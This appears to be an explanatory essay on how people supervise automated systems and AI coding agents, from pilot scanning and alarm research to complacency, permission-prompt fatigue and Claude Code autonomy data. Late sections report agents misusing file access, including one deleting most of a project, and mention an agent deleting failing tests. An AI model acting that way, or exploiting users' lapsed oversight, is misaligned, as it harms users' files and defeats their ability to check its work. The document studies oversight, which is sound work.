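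Other faults leave a limited time to correct them. Suppose a valve sticks and the tank overflows 10 minutes later. An operator who looks every 16 minutes has a 10 in 16 chance, about 63%, of looking before the overflow. If she looked every 10 minutes, she would see every stuck valve before the overflow, though she would need to look slightly more often to leave time to act. Looking more often than that would gain her almost nothing.

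If she looks less often than that, each look protects only against valves that stuck in the 10 minutes before it. A look prevents an average loss of λDL, where D is the time available and L is the loss from an overflow. If this is more than a look costs, she should add looks until no gaps remain, and if it is less, she should not look at all. Under these assumptions, a compromise such as looking every half hour is never the cheapest policy.

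### Whether to inspect a single step

The same comparison of cost and prevented loss applies to one step of an agent's work. Inspect the step if

p × L × q > c

where p is the probability that the step is faulty, L is the loss if a faulty step goes through, q is the chance that the inspection will catch the fault, and c is the cost of inspecting. The left side is the average loss that an inspection prevents.

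In an invented example, a supervisor can undo a file edit but not a deletion. The deletion is one-tenth as likely to be faulty as the edit.

| | Reversible file edit | Irreversible deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a fault (p) | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Loss if a fault goes through (L) | 10 minutes | 40 hours |
| Chance that inspection catches it (q) | 80% | 80% |
| Average loss prevented | 2.4 seconds | 58 seconds |
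| Cost of inspecting (c) | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Better policy | Let it pass | Inspect |

The supervisor should leave the edit unread even though some edits are faulty. If tests will later reveal a bad edit, L includes only the extra work caused by finding it late. She should inspect the edit if she notices a diagnostic cue, since a cue that raised the probability of a fault to 17% would make inspection worth about 80 seconds.

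A low value of q is also a reason not to inspect, but it doesn't make the work any safer. The developer who shipped a feature in Go without being able to judge Go code had little chance of catching a subtle fault by reading it, so under the rule he would have skipped the inspection. When the possible loss is large and q is small, the supervisor needs a better check, such as a test or a reviewer who knows the language.

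The rule also doesn't account for the information gained from an inspection. A few steps that the rule would let pass are still worth inspecting to keep the estimate of p up to date.

### How closely pilots follow the best policy

Early research on pilots didn't establish whether they look at an instrument because it is important or because it changes often. Fitts and colleagues recorded where 40 pilots looked during landings and used the number of looks per second as a measure of an instrument's importance. As Eisma and colleagues recount, Moray later suggested that the pilots might have been looking at the pointers that moved fastest. Fitts's team hadn't recorded the instrument readings, so this couldn't be checked.

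The SEEV model, developed by the psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues, allows for both explanations. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value, the four influences on where people look:

attention to an area = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Each term has a weight that depends on the setting. Salience is how strongly something stands out, as a flashing light does (Jarvis, 2017). Effort is the work of getting to the information, such as turning the head or paging through a menu. Expectancy is how often the person expects the information to change, which corresponds to Senders's bandwidth. Value is how important the information is, or how serious it would be to miss it.

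The optimal version of the model leaves out salience and effort and keeps only expectancy and value. An ideal observer would look where changes are frequent and important, even if the display is inconspicuous or awkwardly placed. Salience and effort pull people away from this pattern, as when the Delft students gave the slowest dial extra looks because it was in the middle. Leaving out effort is a simplification, because a sensible supervisor weighs the time a look takes against its value, and so will check a display that takes 30 seconds to reach less often than one in plain view.

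Wickens, Goh and colleagues (2003), in *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*, tested a model of this kind on 12 instrument-rated pilots, who flew a realistic simulator while watching for other aircraft and reading back radio messages. An expected-value model derived from an earlier experiment accounted for 94% of the variation in where the pilots looked, and for 90% in a second experiment. Other studies found a looser fit. The 2013 review by Wickens and colleagues reports correlations above 0.60 between the full SEEV model's predictions and what pilots looked at and noticed, including in a Boeing 747-400 simulator.

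Predicting where pilots look is easier than predicting what they will miss. Wickens (2009) used an extended version of SEEV to predict how often pilots fail to notice unexpected events. The predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with miss rates in published studies, so the model explained a little over half of the variation. A pilot guided by expectancy will seldom look where nothing has happened before, and can easily miss the first failure there unless noticing it is valuable enough to justify an occasional look.

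*Expertise in Aviation* (Wickens and Dehais, 2019) describes research in which pilots whose scanning was closer to the optimal model were better at spotting possible conflicts with other aircraft. This is only a correlation, and more capable pilots may have been better at both. Wickens and Dehais also cite a study in which experienced pilots directed a larger share of their looks to instruments that help predict what the aircraft will do next. Those instruments give a pilot more time to act and make it safer to leave the others unwatched for a while.

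## Responding to a signal: interrupt, check or wait

When a cue appears, the supervisor has to notice it, work out what it means, and decide whether to stop the system, look for more evidence or wait. Then she has to go back to monitoring everything else.

The right choice depends on how likely a fault now is and on what each response would cost. Take the supervisor from the earlier example, whose AI agent creates four minutes of repair work for every minute it spends off course. Suppose that a check takes her 2 minutes while the agent keeps running, that stopping the agent wastes 15 minutes of good work if nothing was wrong, and that her next regular look is 16 minutes away. If p is the probability of a fault, the average costs in minutes are:

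stop at once: 15 × (1 − p)

check first: 2 + 8p

wait for the next look: 64p

On average, she loses the least time by waiting if p is below about 4%, and by stopping if it is above about 57%. In between, she should check. If a cue raises the probability of a fault to 17%, for example, checking loses her an average of 3.4 minutes, compared with 10.9 for waiting and 12.5 for stopping.

If she can pause the agent without losing work, no damage builds up during the check, and checking is the best choice up to a probability of about 87%. Many systems can't be paused this way. Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues (2022) note in *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* that in 2016 the whole state of South Australia lost power 90 seconds after bad weather damaged a line.

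### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system signals a problem, and reliance means taking no action while it signals none. Meyer's example is a cockpit warning for carburetor ice, which can make an engine fail. A pilot complies by dealing with the ice when the warning comes on, and relies on the system by not worrying about ice while it is off.

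The two responses should depend on different facts, as Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, explain. Compliance should depend on how often an alarm is right, and reliance on how often silence is right:

positive predictive value = P(fault | alarm)

negative predictive value = P(no fault | silence)

The cue in the earlier example of 20,000 steps has a positive predictive value of 17% and a negative predictive value of 99.9%. A supervisor can therefore rely heavily on the cue's absence and still comply readily with the cue by opening every step that shows it, so wide autonomy is consistent with sharp reactions.

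In experiments, people don't keep the two responses as separate as they should. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to hold a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. Three of the four groups had an alarm and knew in advance which kind of error to expect from it.

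| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Response time when a true alarm sounded | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |

Misses didn't reduce compliance. The miss-prone alarm was always right when it sounded, and students responded to it as fast as to the perfect one. They took about four times as long to respond to the alarm prone to false alarms, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They still complied with about a third of the false alarms.

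Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by how well students controlled the target before any alarm had sounded. Students with the miss-prone alarm did worse than those with the perfect one, understandably, because they had to watch the gauge. Students with the alarm prone to false alarms could safely have ignored the gauge while the alarm was silent, because it never missed a failure, but they evidently kept checking. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 in the miss-prone group and no more than 131 in the other two. The difference between 243 and 182 could be chance, but false alarms clearly reduced reliance as well as compliance. Students with this alarm also detected failures less well than those with no alarm.

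One possible explanation is that people notice a false alarm at once but may never find out about a miss. Wiczorek and colleagues tested this by making both errors equally visible. In their study, 60 students searched blurred images for the digit 3 after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat." After every image, they learned whether they had been right. The researchers measured how far each color shifted a student's response criterion from its level without cues.

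People complied with the red cue about equally whether the green cue was right 75% or 95% of the time. But when the red cue was right only 75% of the time, people no longer relied on the green cue, even though it was right 90% of the time. Visibility alone therefore doesn't explain the asymmetry. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing a threat than of raising a false alarm, so any sign of unreliability makes them more watchful.

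Both were laboratory tasks in which half of the trials contained a fault, so they don't show how people react to a rare alarm after months without one. But they suggest that an AI agent that raises too many needless alerts could make it harder for a supervisor to look away, even if it never misses a fault.

### Recognizing what is happening

Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, describes how experienced people can interpret a situation and act within seconds. In his recognition-primed decision model, they don't list the options and compare them. They go through these steps:

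1. They compare the situation with patterns they have learned. If it is unfamiliar, they look for more information and reassess it.
2. If it is familiar, they know which cues matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic, and what people usually do.
3. If something happens that doesn't fit their expectations, they go back to gathering information.
4. Otherwise they imagine how the usual action would work out in this particular case.
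5. If it would work, they do it. If it would almost work, they adapt it, and if it wouldn't, they consider the next most typical action.

The model came from interviews with 26 fire commanders, who had 23 years of experience on average. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) identified 156 points at which a commander could have chosen differently. At 127 of them, the commander relied on matching the situation to a familiar type. The commanders made 132 of the decisions in less than a minute, and often didn't feel they had made a decision.

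A fire officer led his crew into a burning house and found flames at the back of the ground floor. Water had less effect on them than he expected, and the room was unusually hot and quiet. He couldn't explain this, but he ordered his crew out, and the floor collapsed very soon afterwards. The main fire had been in the basement, which nobody had suspected. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they had in fires he knew.

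The officer's expectations failed at the model's third step. With lives at risk, he was right not to stay and gather information. He only needed to know that he no longer understood the fire, and he could look for the cause from outside.

Waiting can be skilled too, if the person knows what should happen and by when. At a fire in a plastics factory, a commander aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. If he was hitting the base of the fire, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It hadn't after about 30 seconds, so he concluded that the fire was further inside.

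The interviews are better evidence of how experts decide than of whether their decisions are good. The commanders were recalling events, some years old, and the researchers weren't assessing whether the decisions were correct. The decision times also leave out the time commanders spent making sense of the situation, which Klein and colleagues consider the most important part in many cases.

### Too early or too late

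A supervisor who waits for more evidence may understand the problem better but have less time to fix it. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this trade-off in 1990s plans to let pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Air traffic controllers would step in only when something went wrong, an arrangement called management by exception.

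Dekker and Woods gave four controllers, a pilot and an airline dispatcher an imaginary incident to solve together. Two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude. It had just announced a climb, so nobody knew how high it was. The group also couldn't agree on whether it would continue to its home base or land at the nearest suitable airport.

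One controller proposed taking direct control of all the incoming aircraft and spacing them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be a "mad scramble" and might waste airspace. If pilots had to announce every maneuver, the messages would overwhelm the controllers. Controlling only the aircraft at the front would leave those behind free to do something unexpected. A general warning would help little, since nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Finally one controller asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?"

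The controllers had to decide when to intervene, how many aircraft to include, and how much freedom to take from each pilot, and each decision limited the others. If they intervened early, they had to include many aircraft because they didn't yet know which ones were in danger. This made the intervention disruptive and hard to justify. If they waited, they would know which aircraft to direct, but might only have time to give detailed instructions to a few.

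Automatic alarms don't remove the dilemma, because whoever sets the alarm level still has to choose between warning too early and warning too late. Dekker and Woods also distinguish anomalies from exceptions. An anomaly is a departure from what should be happening, and an exception is a judgment that those in charge aren't handling the anomaly well or soon won't be able to. A failed test is an anomaly in a coding agent's work. The supervisor may not need to act if the agent is already fixing the code, but she does if it has started deleting the tests. Alarms often can't make this distinction. For example, *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) mentions air traffic alarms that continue because the software hasn't recognized the controller's solution.

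Supervisors may also find it hard to learn the right timing. If a controller steps in early and nothing happens, she can't tell whether the intervention was necessary. If she steps in late and has a narrow escape, she is likely to act earlier for a while. Dekker and Woods expect people to swing back and forth between stepping in early and stepping in late.

This study involved six people, static radar pictures and a hypothetical system. Dekker and Woods argue that training and experience can't remove the dilemma, but the study couldn't test this because participants had no chance to practice. Dekker and Woods also cite some evidence from real systems, a 1976 report that supervisors in newly automated steel plants often let problems escalate because they didn't know how their own actions would interfere with the automatic corrections. The dilemma should be milder for someone who can safely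 pause an AI agent, since the problem won't get worse while she investigates.

### How railway operators handle alarms

In *Alarm handling for health monitoring* (2016), Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues at the University of Nottingham observed six operators for 18 hours in a control room that supplies electricity to railway lines in London. The researchers recorded 22 alarms. The operators expected half of them because maintenance or testing was under way.

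The operators went through four stages. They noticed the alarm, accepted it after deciding it was genuine, analyzed its cause, and cleared it. They cleared an alarm once they had a plan for dealing with the fault, even if nobody had repaired it yet, so they still had to follow it up.

Operators took 78 seconds on average to handle unexpected alarms and about 23 seconds to handle expected ones. In one unexpected case, the operator responded to the alarm within three seconds. He suspected that a reading had dropped below its threshold, so he checked the reading at another location. It was also low, which supported his explanation. Operators used the telephone more with expected alarms, probably because they were already talking to the maintenance crew.

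Operators often interpreted an alarm by matching it to one they remembered. If the match was incomplete, they stretched the evidence to fit. This saves time but can lead to the wrong answer. Operators told Dadashi and colleagues about unexpected alarms that people had wrongly attributed to engineering work under way in the same area. According to the researchers, this would have caused major problems if the operators hadn't noticed the difference promptly. Operators saw a similar risk on night shifts, when planned maintenance causes most alarms. These are recollections, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen or how many go unnoticed.

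Good operators also seem to look at their displays differently once they know something is wrong. Afzal and colleagues cite a process control study in which successful and unsuccessful participants spread their gaze about equally during normal operation. After a warning, the successful ones concentrated on the relevant readings while they dealt with the problem. An operator who does this has to widen her attention again afterwards, or she may miss the next fault.

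### What makes a reaction sharp

A sharp reaction is selective, timely enough and followed by a relevant check. It is selective if the supervisor responds much more often to diagnostic cues than to ordinary activity. Frequent stops alone don't show selectivity, since people also interrupt coding agents for reasons unrelated to faults.

A reaction is timely if it comes before the harm becomes hard to undo. Two minutes is far too slow for a failing power grid but may be fine for a coding agent working on a copy of the program. Speed alone doesn't show skill. In the rail simulation described earlier, the participants who were better at using cues were slower.

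A check is relevant if a fault would probably change its result. Suppose an alarm sounds while a crew is working on the line. An operator might see the crew on the schedule and accept the alarm within seconds, but the crew would be on the schedule whether or not it had caused the alarm. Calling the crew to ask whether they have just switched off that circuit takes longer, but the answer could reveal a real fault.

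## How supervisors stop reviewing

A supervisor can react to a cue only if she still looks where it would appear. After an automated system has worked well for a long time, looking there seems useless, and other work usually needs her attention. She may keep answering the system's requests, but increasingly out of habit.

### What a clean record teaches

A careful person can drift into this by learning from experience. A step is worth inspecting if p × L × q is greater than c, and each step that goes well lowers her estimate of p, the probability of a fault. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every fault rate as equally likely at the start, gives the probability of a fault after n sound steps and no faulty ones as

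p = 1/(n + 2)

In the earlier example of an irreversible deletion, a fault loses 40 hours and a 30-second inspection catches 80% of faults. Inspecting therefore saves time on average as long as p, the probability of a fault, is above 1 in 3,840. A supervisor who has established that 4,000 deletions were sound estimates p at about 1 in 4,000, so she can reasonably stop inspecting them.

Now suppose that she read only 200 of the 4,000 deletions and approved the rest unread, and that a bad deletion wouldn't become obvious on its own. Because each reading had an 80% chance of catching a fault, the 200 readings give her about as much evidence as 160 perfect ones. Her estimate of p should be about 1 in 160, so spending half a minute reading the next deletion would prevent 12 minutes of loss on average. But she remembers 4,000 deletions without a problem. If she counts unread deletions as sound,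 her estimate will keep falling however often the agent makes silent faults.

Competing work raises c as well. A 30-second inspection costs more than 30 seconds if a second agent sits idle until she has finished.

### The flight simulation experiments

People in aviation blamed accidents on complacency long before anyone had measured its effect on performance. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh first measured it in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Across two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions.

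In the main experiment, participants manually kept a moving target centered with a joystick and switched pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks at the right level. The computer automatically monitored engine gauges for malfunctions. It sometimes missed one, and the participant was then supposed to notice the gauge and respond.

For some participants, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 14 of every 16 (87.5%) or 9 of every 16 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two rates every 10 minutes.

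Participants using automation with constant reliability detected about 33% of its failures, while those using automation with variable reliability detected about 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. The variable automation caught about 72% of malfunctions overall, halfway between the two constant levels, so average reliability can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that participants who saw the automation get better and worse had a reason to keep checking it.

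Participants may have stopped checking automation that missed almost half of all malfunctions because they didn't know how unreliable it was. A person who overlooks a failure doesn't find out that it happened.

In the other experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges. They detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. The failures were therefore easy enough to see when participants had no other task.

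Later research supports the finding about workload better than the one about reliability. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants each monitored three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They detected fewer failures when their workload was high, but the share they detected was about the same on all three displays. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention fairly evenly among the displays. People who closely matched their attention to each display's reliability would be expected to watch the 70% display more than the 95% one.

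The same participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, which at least draw attention to a particular place on the display.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* explains the decline in monitoring as a learned habit of not responding, rather than a decision to trust the automation. A connectionist model is a simulated network that learns by strengthening some connections and weakening others. When automation deals with a malfunction, the operator sees the gauge move, does nothing, and no harm follows. After many repetitions, a network trained on such events tends to do nothing when a gauge moves, even when the automation has failed. The model reproduces both the decline in monitoring and the advantage of variable reliability.

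### How this differs from the vigilance decrement

People also get worse at watching for rare signals simply from doing it for a while, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s, in research prompted by the work of wartime radar operators. He had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report the occasional jump of twice the usual distance. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, by Sharpe and Tyndall, cites research in which trained lifeguards became significantly worse at watching for drowning swimmers within 10 minutes.

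Psychologists disagree about why performance declines during prolonged monitoring. According to resource theories, attention is limited and continuous use depletes it. According to the mindlessness theory, a monotonous task makes responses automatic, so the mind wanders. In a third theory, people still have the attention but gradually lose control over where it goes. Sharpe and Tyndall find gaps in all three. Resource theories, for example, don't easily explain why a short break or a change in the task restores performance so quickly.

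Time on the task doesn't explain the results of the 1993 experiments. Participants with constant and variable automation worked for equally long, but only those with constant automation did badly. Participants who only watched the gauges had the most monotonous job, yet they did well. But the experiments weren't a severe test of vigilance, because the sessions were short and the automation failed between two and seven times every 10 minutes. A supervisor who waits weeks for a fault could suffer from both declining vigilance and the effect of constant automation.

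The remedy for inattention also depends on its cause. A developer who is tired after three hours of reading permission requests may read the next one properly after a break. A break won't help if she has come to believe that the requests are never worth reading, because she will still approve the next one unread.

Sharpe and Tyndall also describe an opportunity cost model, in which the mind keeps weighing the benefit of attending to a task against the benefit of doing something else. If this model is right, part of the vigilance decrement comes from the same calculation that leads supervisors to neglect a reliable system.

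### An account based on attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey reviewed the seventeen years of research that followed the flight simulation experiments. They concluded that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias, the tendency to go along with a decision aid instead of looking for other evidence. Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for people's attention, and people attend to the manual tasks because those won't get done without them.

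In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, a person's potential for complacency depends on their attitude to automation and on how reliable and consistent the system has been. Under a heavy workload, this potential leads the person to pay less attention to the automated task. Because the system seldom fails, the neglect usually has no consequences, and the person comes to see it as harmless. Each uneventful period then encourages less checking in the next. Parasuraman and Manzey compare this to what other psychologists had called learned carelessness.

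A failure can break the loop by making the supervisor trust the system less and check it more, but only if she notices the failure or suffers from it.

Expertise doesn't reliably prevent complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't overcome it. In one experiment, experienced air traffic controllers used an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed to report a conflict, they were less likely to detect it than when they had no aid. The controllers knew how to find conflicts, but the aid changed how they looked for them.

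The evidence on instructions comes mainly from research on automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A warning would probably have little effect on complacency either, because most supervisors already know that the system can fail, and a reminder doesn't give them more time or show them where to look.

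Selective supervisors and complacent operators both shift their attention away from the parts of a system that seldom fail. Telling them apart requires knowing how much attention those parts needed.

### How often should they have looked?

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray and the systems engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to complacency research because even perfect sampling misses some faults. They argued that a missed fault is evidence of complacency only if the person sampled the source less often than an optimal observer would have. Moray called the opposite mistake, looking more often than necessary, skepticism.

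The detection rates from 1993 show why this matters. Suppose that each failure stayed visible for 10 seconds and that a single look would reveal it. A participant who looked every T seconds, where T is more than 10, would catch this share of the failures:

share caught = 10/T

On these assumptions, a detection rate of 33% would mean that participants looked every 30 seconds, and a rate of 82% would mean that they looked about every 12 seconds. The participants with variable automation would therefore have looked about two and a half times as often.

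The calculation doesn't establish which group was right. If the joystick and fuel tasks were important enough, checking every 30 seconds may have been the better policy, and the participants who caught 82% of the failures may have been wasting effort. Both groups faced failures at a similar average rate, so they probably weren't both sampling optimally. But the missed failures alone can't show that the group that missed more was the one sampling poorly.

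To tell whether supervisors have become complacent, researchers need to record where they look and compare it with a standard. Bagheri and Jamieson tried this in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They worked out the best way to sample a multi-task flight simulation in which one task was automated, and assigned a penalty to the strategies participants used.

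Their first result was that the best strategy should be the same however reliable the automation is. The interval formula given earlier instead recommends fewer looks when fewer faults are left to find. The best strategy depends on which losses the model includes. If the observer needs to keep track of the gauges themselves, for example, how often to look depends on how fast the gauges change, and the automation's record makes no difference.

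Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to data from earlier research. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, as the complacency account would predict. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when it should have become less efficient if a growing record of success had been making them complacent. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency didn't explain the poor monitoring.

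This seriously undermines the idea that monitoring steadily gets worse, at least in this simulation. The participants may simply have been learning how to divide their attention among unfamiliar tasks. But the conclusion depends on the penalties in the model, and a larger penalty for a missed failure could change which strategies look efficient. A few laboratory sessions also can't rule out a decline over months of real work, when people already know the task well and failures are much rarer.

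### Does complacency explain anything?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made a more basic criticism. They used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that researchers have adopted without making it scientific. They first objected that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. One well-known definition of complacency is a state with "a low index of suspicion." An investigator who reads this still doesn't know which instrument the operator neglected, for how long, or why.

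Dekker and Hollnagel also objected that folk models can't be proved wrong. Suppose an operator misses a fault and investigators blame complacency. If their only evidence of complacency is the missed fault, the explanation is circular, and every missed fault will confirm it. Their third objection was that people stretch these models to cover situations the models were never meant for. Dekker and Hollnagel recommended paying less attention to inferred states of mind and more to the characteristics of people's performance.

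In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the related concepts of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure each one through behavior, physiology and people's own ratings, and can test predictions about it. They also argued that all three are distinct from performance. A pilot, for example, can have a high workload and still fly well.

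The reply is convincing about workload, which researchers can measure before anything goes wrong. It gives less support to the concept of complacency, which isn't one of the three ideas it defends. Trust and complacency are related, but they aren't the same, since a supervisor can trust a system highly, with good reason, and still check it as often as she should.

Moray and Inagaki proposed their standard as a criticism, but it makes the concept of complacency easier to defend. If complacency means looking less often than an optimal observer would, investigators can establish it without knowing whether the person missed anything. A supervisor can be complacent when nothing fails, and can miss a fault without being complacent. A claim of complacency can also turn out to be false, as Bagheri and Jamieson's analysis shows. Many accident reports don't meet this standard because nobody recorded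 where the operator was looking or worked out where she should have looked, so Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint is justified in those cases.

Even a sound finding of complacency describes what the supervisor did but not why. The cause might be a second task, a misleadingly clean record, or a display that takes 30 seconds to reach, and each calls for a different remedy.

### Permission prompts that people stop reading

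A user has to answer every permission prompt from an AI agent, whereas an operator in the flight simulation could leave the engine gauges unwatched for minutes. But people react less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequence, a process called habituation, and a user who has pressed "approve" hundreds of times can do it without taking in the words.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accept 93% of prompts, an earlier figure than the 97% quoted at the start. The post presents the loss of attention as a fact but doesn't measure it, and a high acceptance rate doesn't measure it either. More direct evidence comes from the respondents who told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful.

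Users can also turn off the prompts. Claude Code has a setting that disables all of them, with the word "dangerously" in its name. Users can instead grant standing permission for a type of command. Anthropic found that many users had created very broad rules for convenience, such as one that allows any shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system). When these users switch to auto mode, in which a second AI model screens risky actions, the software drops these rules because the commands that can do the most damage would otherwise bypass the screening.

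Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of the consequences in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. They collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm to someone, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any effect.

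Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in the AI model, the user's review, and the harness, which is the software that runs the model's commands and asks for permission. Most reports had more than one cause.

| Cause | Reports, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Harness | 218 |
| AI model | 168 |
| User review | 105 |
| – actions approved automatically | 80 |
| – prompts that didn't tell the user enough | 31 |

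In the 80 reports, users had typically turned on auto-approve, which programmers also call "YOLO mode." Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the number of approval prompts, which can reach hundreds in a session.

The 31 reports of uninformative prompts point to a different problem, which is that a prompt usually shows the command the agent wants to run but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation step, but approving it runs whatever code is in setup.py. Another prompt showed a dense line of code for replacing one word in a file. The user could approve it and tell the agent not to ask again about the editing command it used. That command can alter other files too, so one keypress could let the agent make many later edits without asking.

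A user loses little by skipping a prompt like this, because its q is very low. Skipping it does harm if she gets into the habit and then skips an informative prompt too. This seems likely because the two kinds look much alike, but the reports aren't enough to establish it.

Other safeguards can also wear people down. Some harnesses run commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files the commands can reach. When the sandbox blocks legitimate work, the harness offers to run the command again outside it. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers led users to turn the sandbox off. One user of Cursor, another coding tool, disabled its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

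These figures don't show how dangerous it is to switch off prompts. People seldom post a report when nothing has gone wrong, and nobody knows how many users ran agents in YOLO mode without trouble over the same two years. If half of all users had switched off the prompts, 80 of the 290 reports would be fewer than expected by chance. An AI agent also did much of the labeling, although Zhong and colleagues labeled the first 100 reports themselves and checked the agent's work.

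A user who switches off the prompts may still be supervising. In 83% of the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks that record when the user noticed, the user noticed immediately. Among the reports that record whether the files could be recovered, 40% describe a loss that was at least partly permanent. Some of these users may have been paying close attention but had no chance to act between the command and the damage.

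## What approval and interruption records can show

A user who switches off permission prompts leaves no approvals in the log, so her interruptions may be the only sign that she is still supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how often people use auto-approve in Claude Code with how often they interrupt it. The paper tracks both rates by number of sessions completed, for users who signed up after September 19, 2025.

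Users with fewer than 50 sessions fully auto-approved about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is a stretch of the agent's work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

Anthropic explains the two trends as a change of strategy as users gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring" and suggests that experienced users may also have better instincts about when to step in.

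The result counts against widespread inattention, because experienced users who had stopped paying attention should have interrupted less. But the rise is small. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. An average can also hide large differences between people. If half of the experienced users interrupted 18% of turns and the other half never interrupted, the average would still be 9%.

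### Why people interrupt

Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reasons account for about two-thirds of them.

| Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
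| To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the first reason clearly involves the content of the agent's work, and it also covers users who had forgotten to mention something. A user who stops a slow agent has noticed the delay but may not have looked at what the agent was doing. The last three reasons, which make up 19% of the total, can apply even when the agent has made no mistake.

Anthropic gives one breakdown of interruptions for all users, not separate ones by experience. If a third of interruptions were corrections at every level of experience, the share of turns in which users correct the agent would rise with experience from about 1.6% to about 2.9%. But the extra interruptions could come partly from people who have learned to stop the agent once they have what they need.

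### Other explanations for the rise

Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility, and in its data people interrupt more often as tasks become more complex. To separate the effect of experience from that of difficulty, analysts would have to compare new and experienced users on similar tasks.

The users who stay may also differ from those who leave. Suppose that a third of new users interrupt 9% of turns and the rest interrupt 3%, for an average of 5%. If only the first group keeps using the product, the average will rise to 9% without anyone changing their behavior. This is a concern here because Anthropic published the study five months after the first of these users signed up. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day, which few casual users would do.

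Claude Code's default settings could have contributed too. At the time, the program required approval unless the user changed the settings, so some new users may have approved every step only because they hadn't found auto-approve. Once they switched to it, they would have had to interrupt a bad step instead of refusing it in advance.

A short calculation gives an idea of how much this switch could explain. Let m be the interruption rate in sessions with manual approval and a the rate in sessions with auto-approve. If neither rate changes with experience, then

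0.8m + 0.2a = 5%

0.6m + 0.4a = 9%

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.2(a − m) = 4%, so a is 20 percentage points higher than m. Substituting this into the first equation gives m = 1% and a = 21%. The switch to auto-approve can therefore explain the whole rise only if people interrupt 21 times as often under auto-approve as under manual approval. If the difference is smaller, the switch explains less of the rise. Each row below starts from the observed 5% for new users.

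| Interruptions under auto-approve, relative to manual | Manual rate | Auto-approve rate | Predicted rate for experienced users | Share of the rise explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 2 times | 4.2% | 8.3% | 5.8% | 21% |
| 5 times | 2.8% | 13.9% | 7.2% | 56% |
| 10 times | 1.8% | 17.9% | 8.2% | 80% |
| 21 times | 1.0% | 21.0% | 9.0% | 100% |

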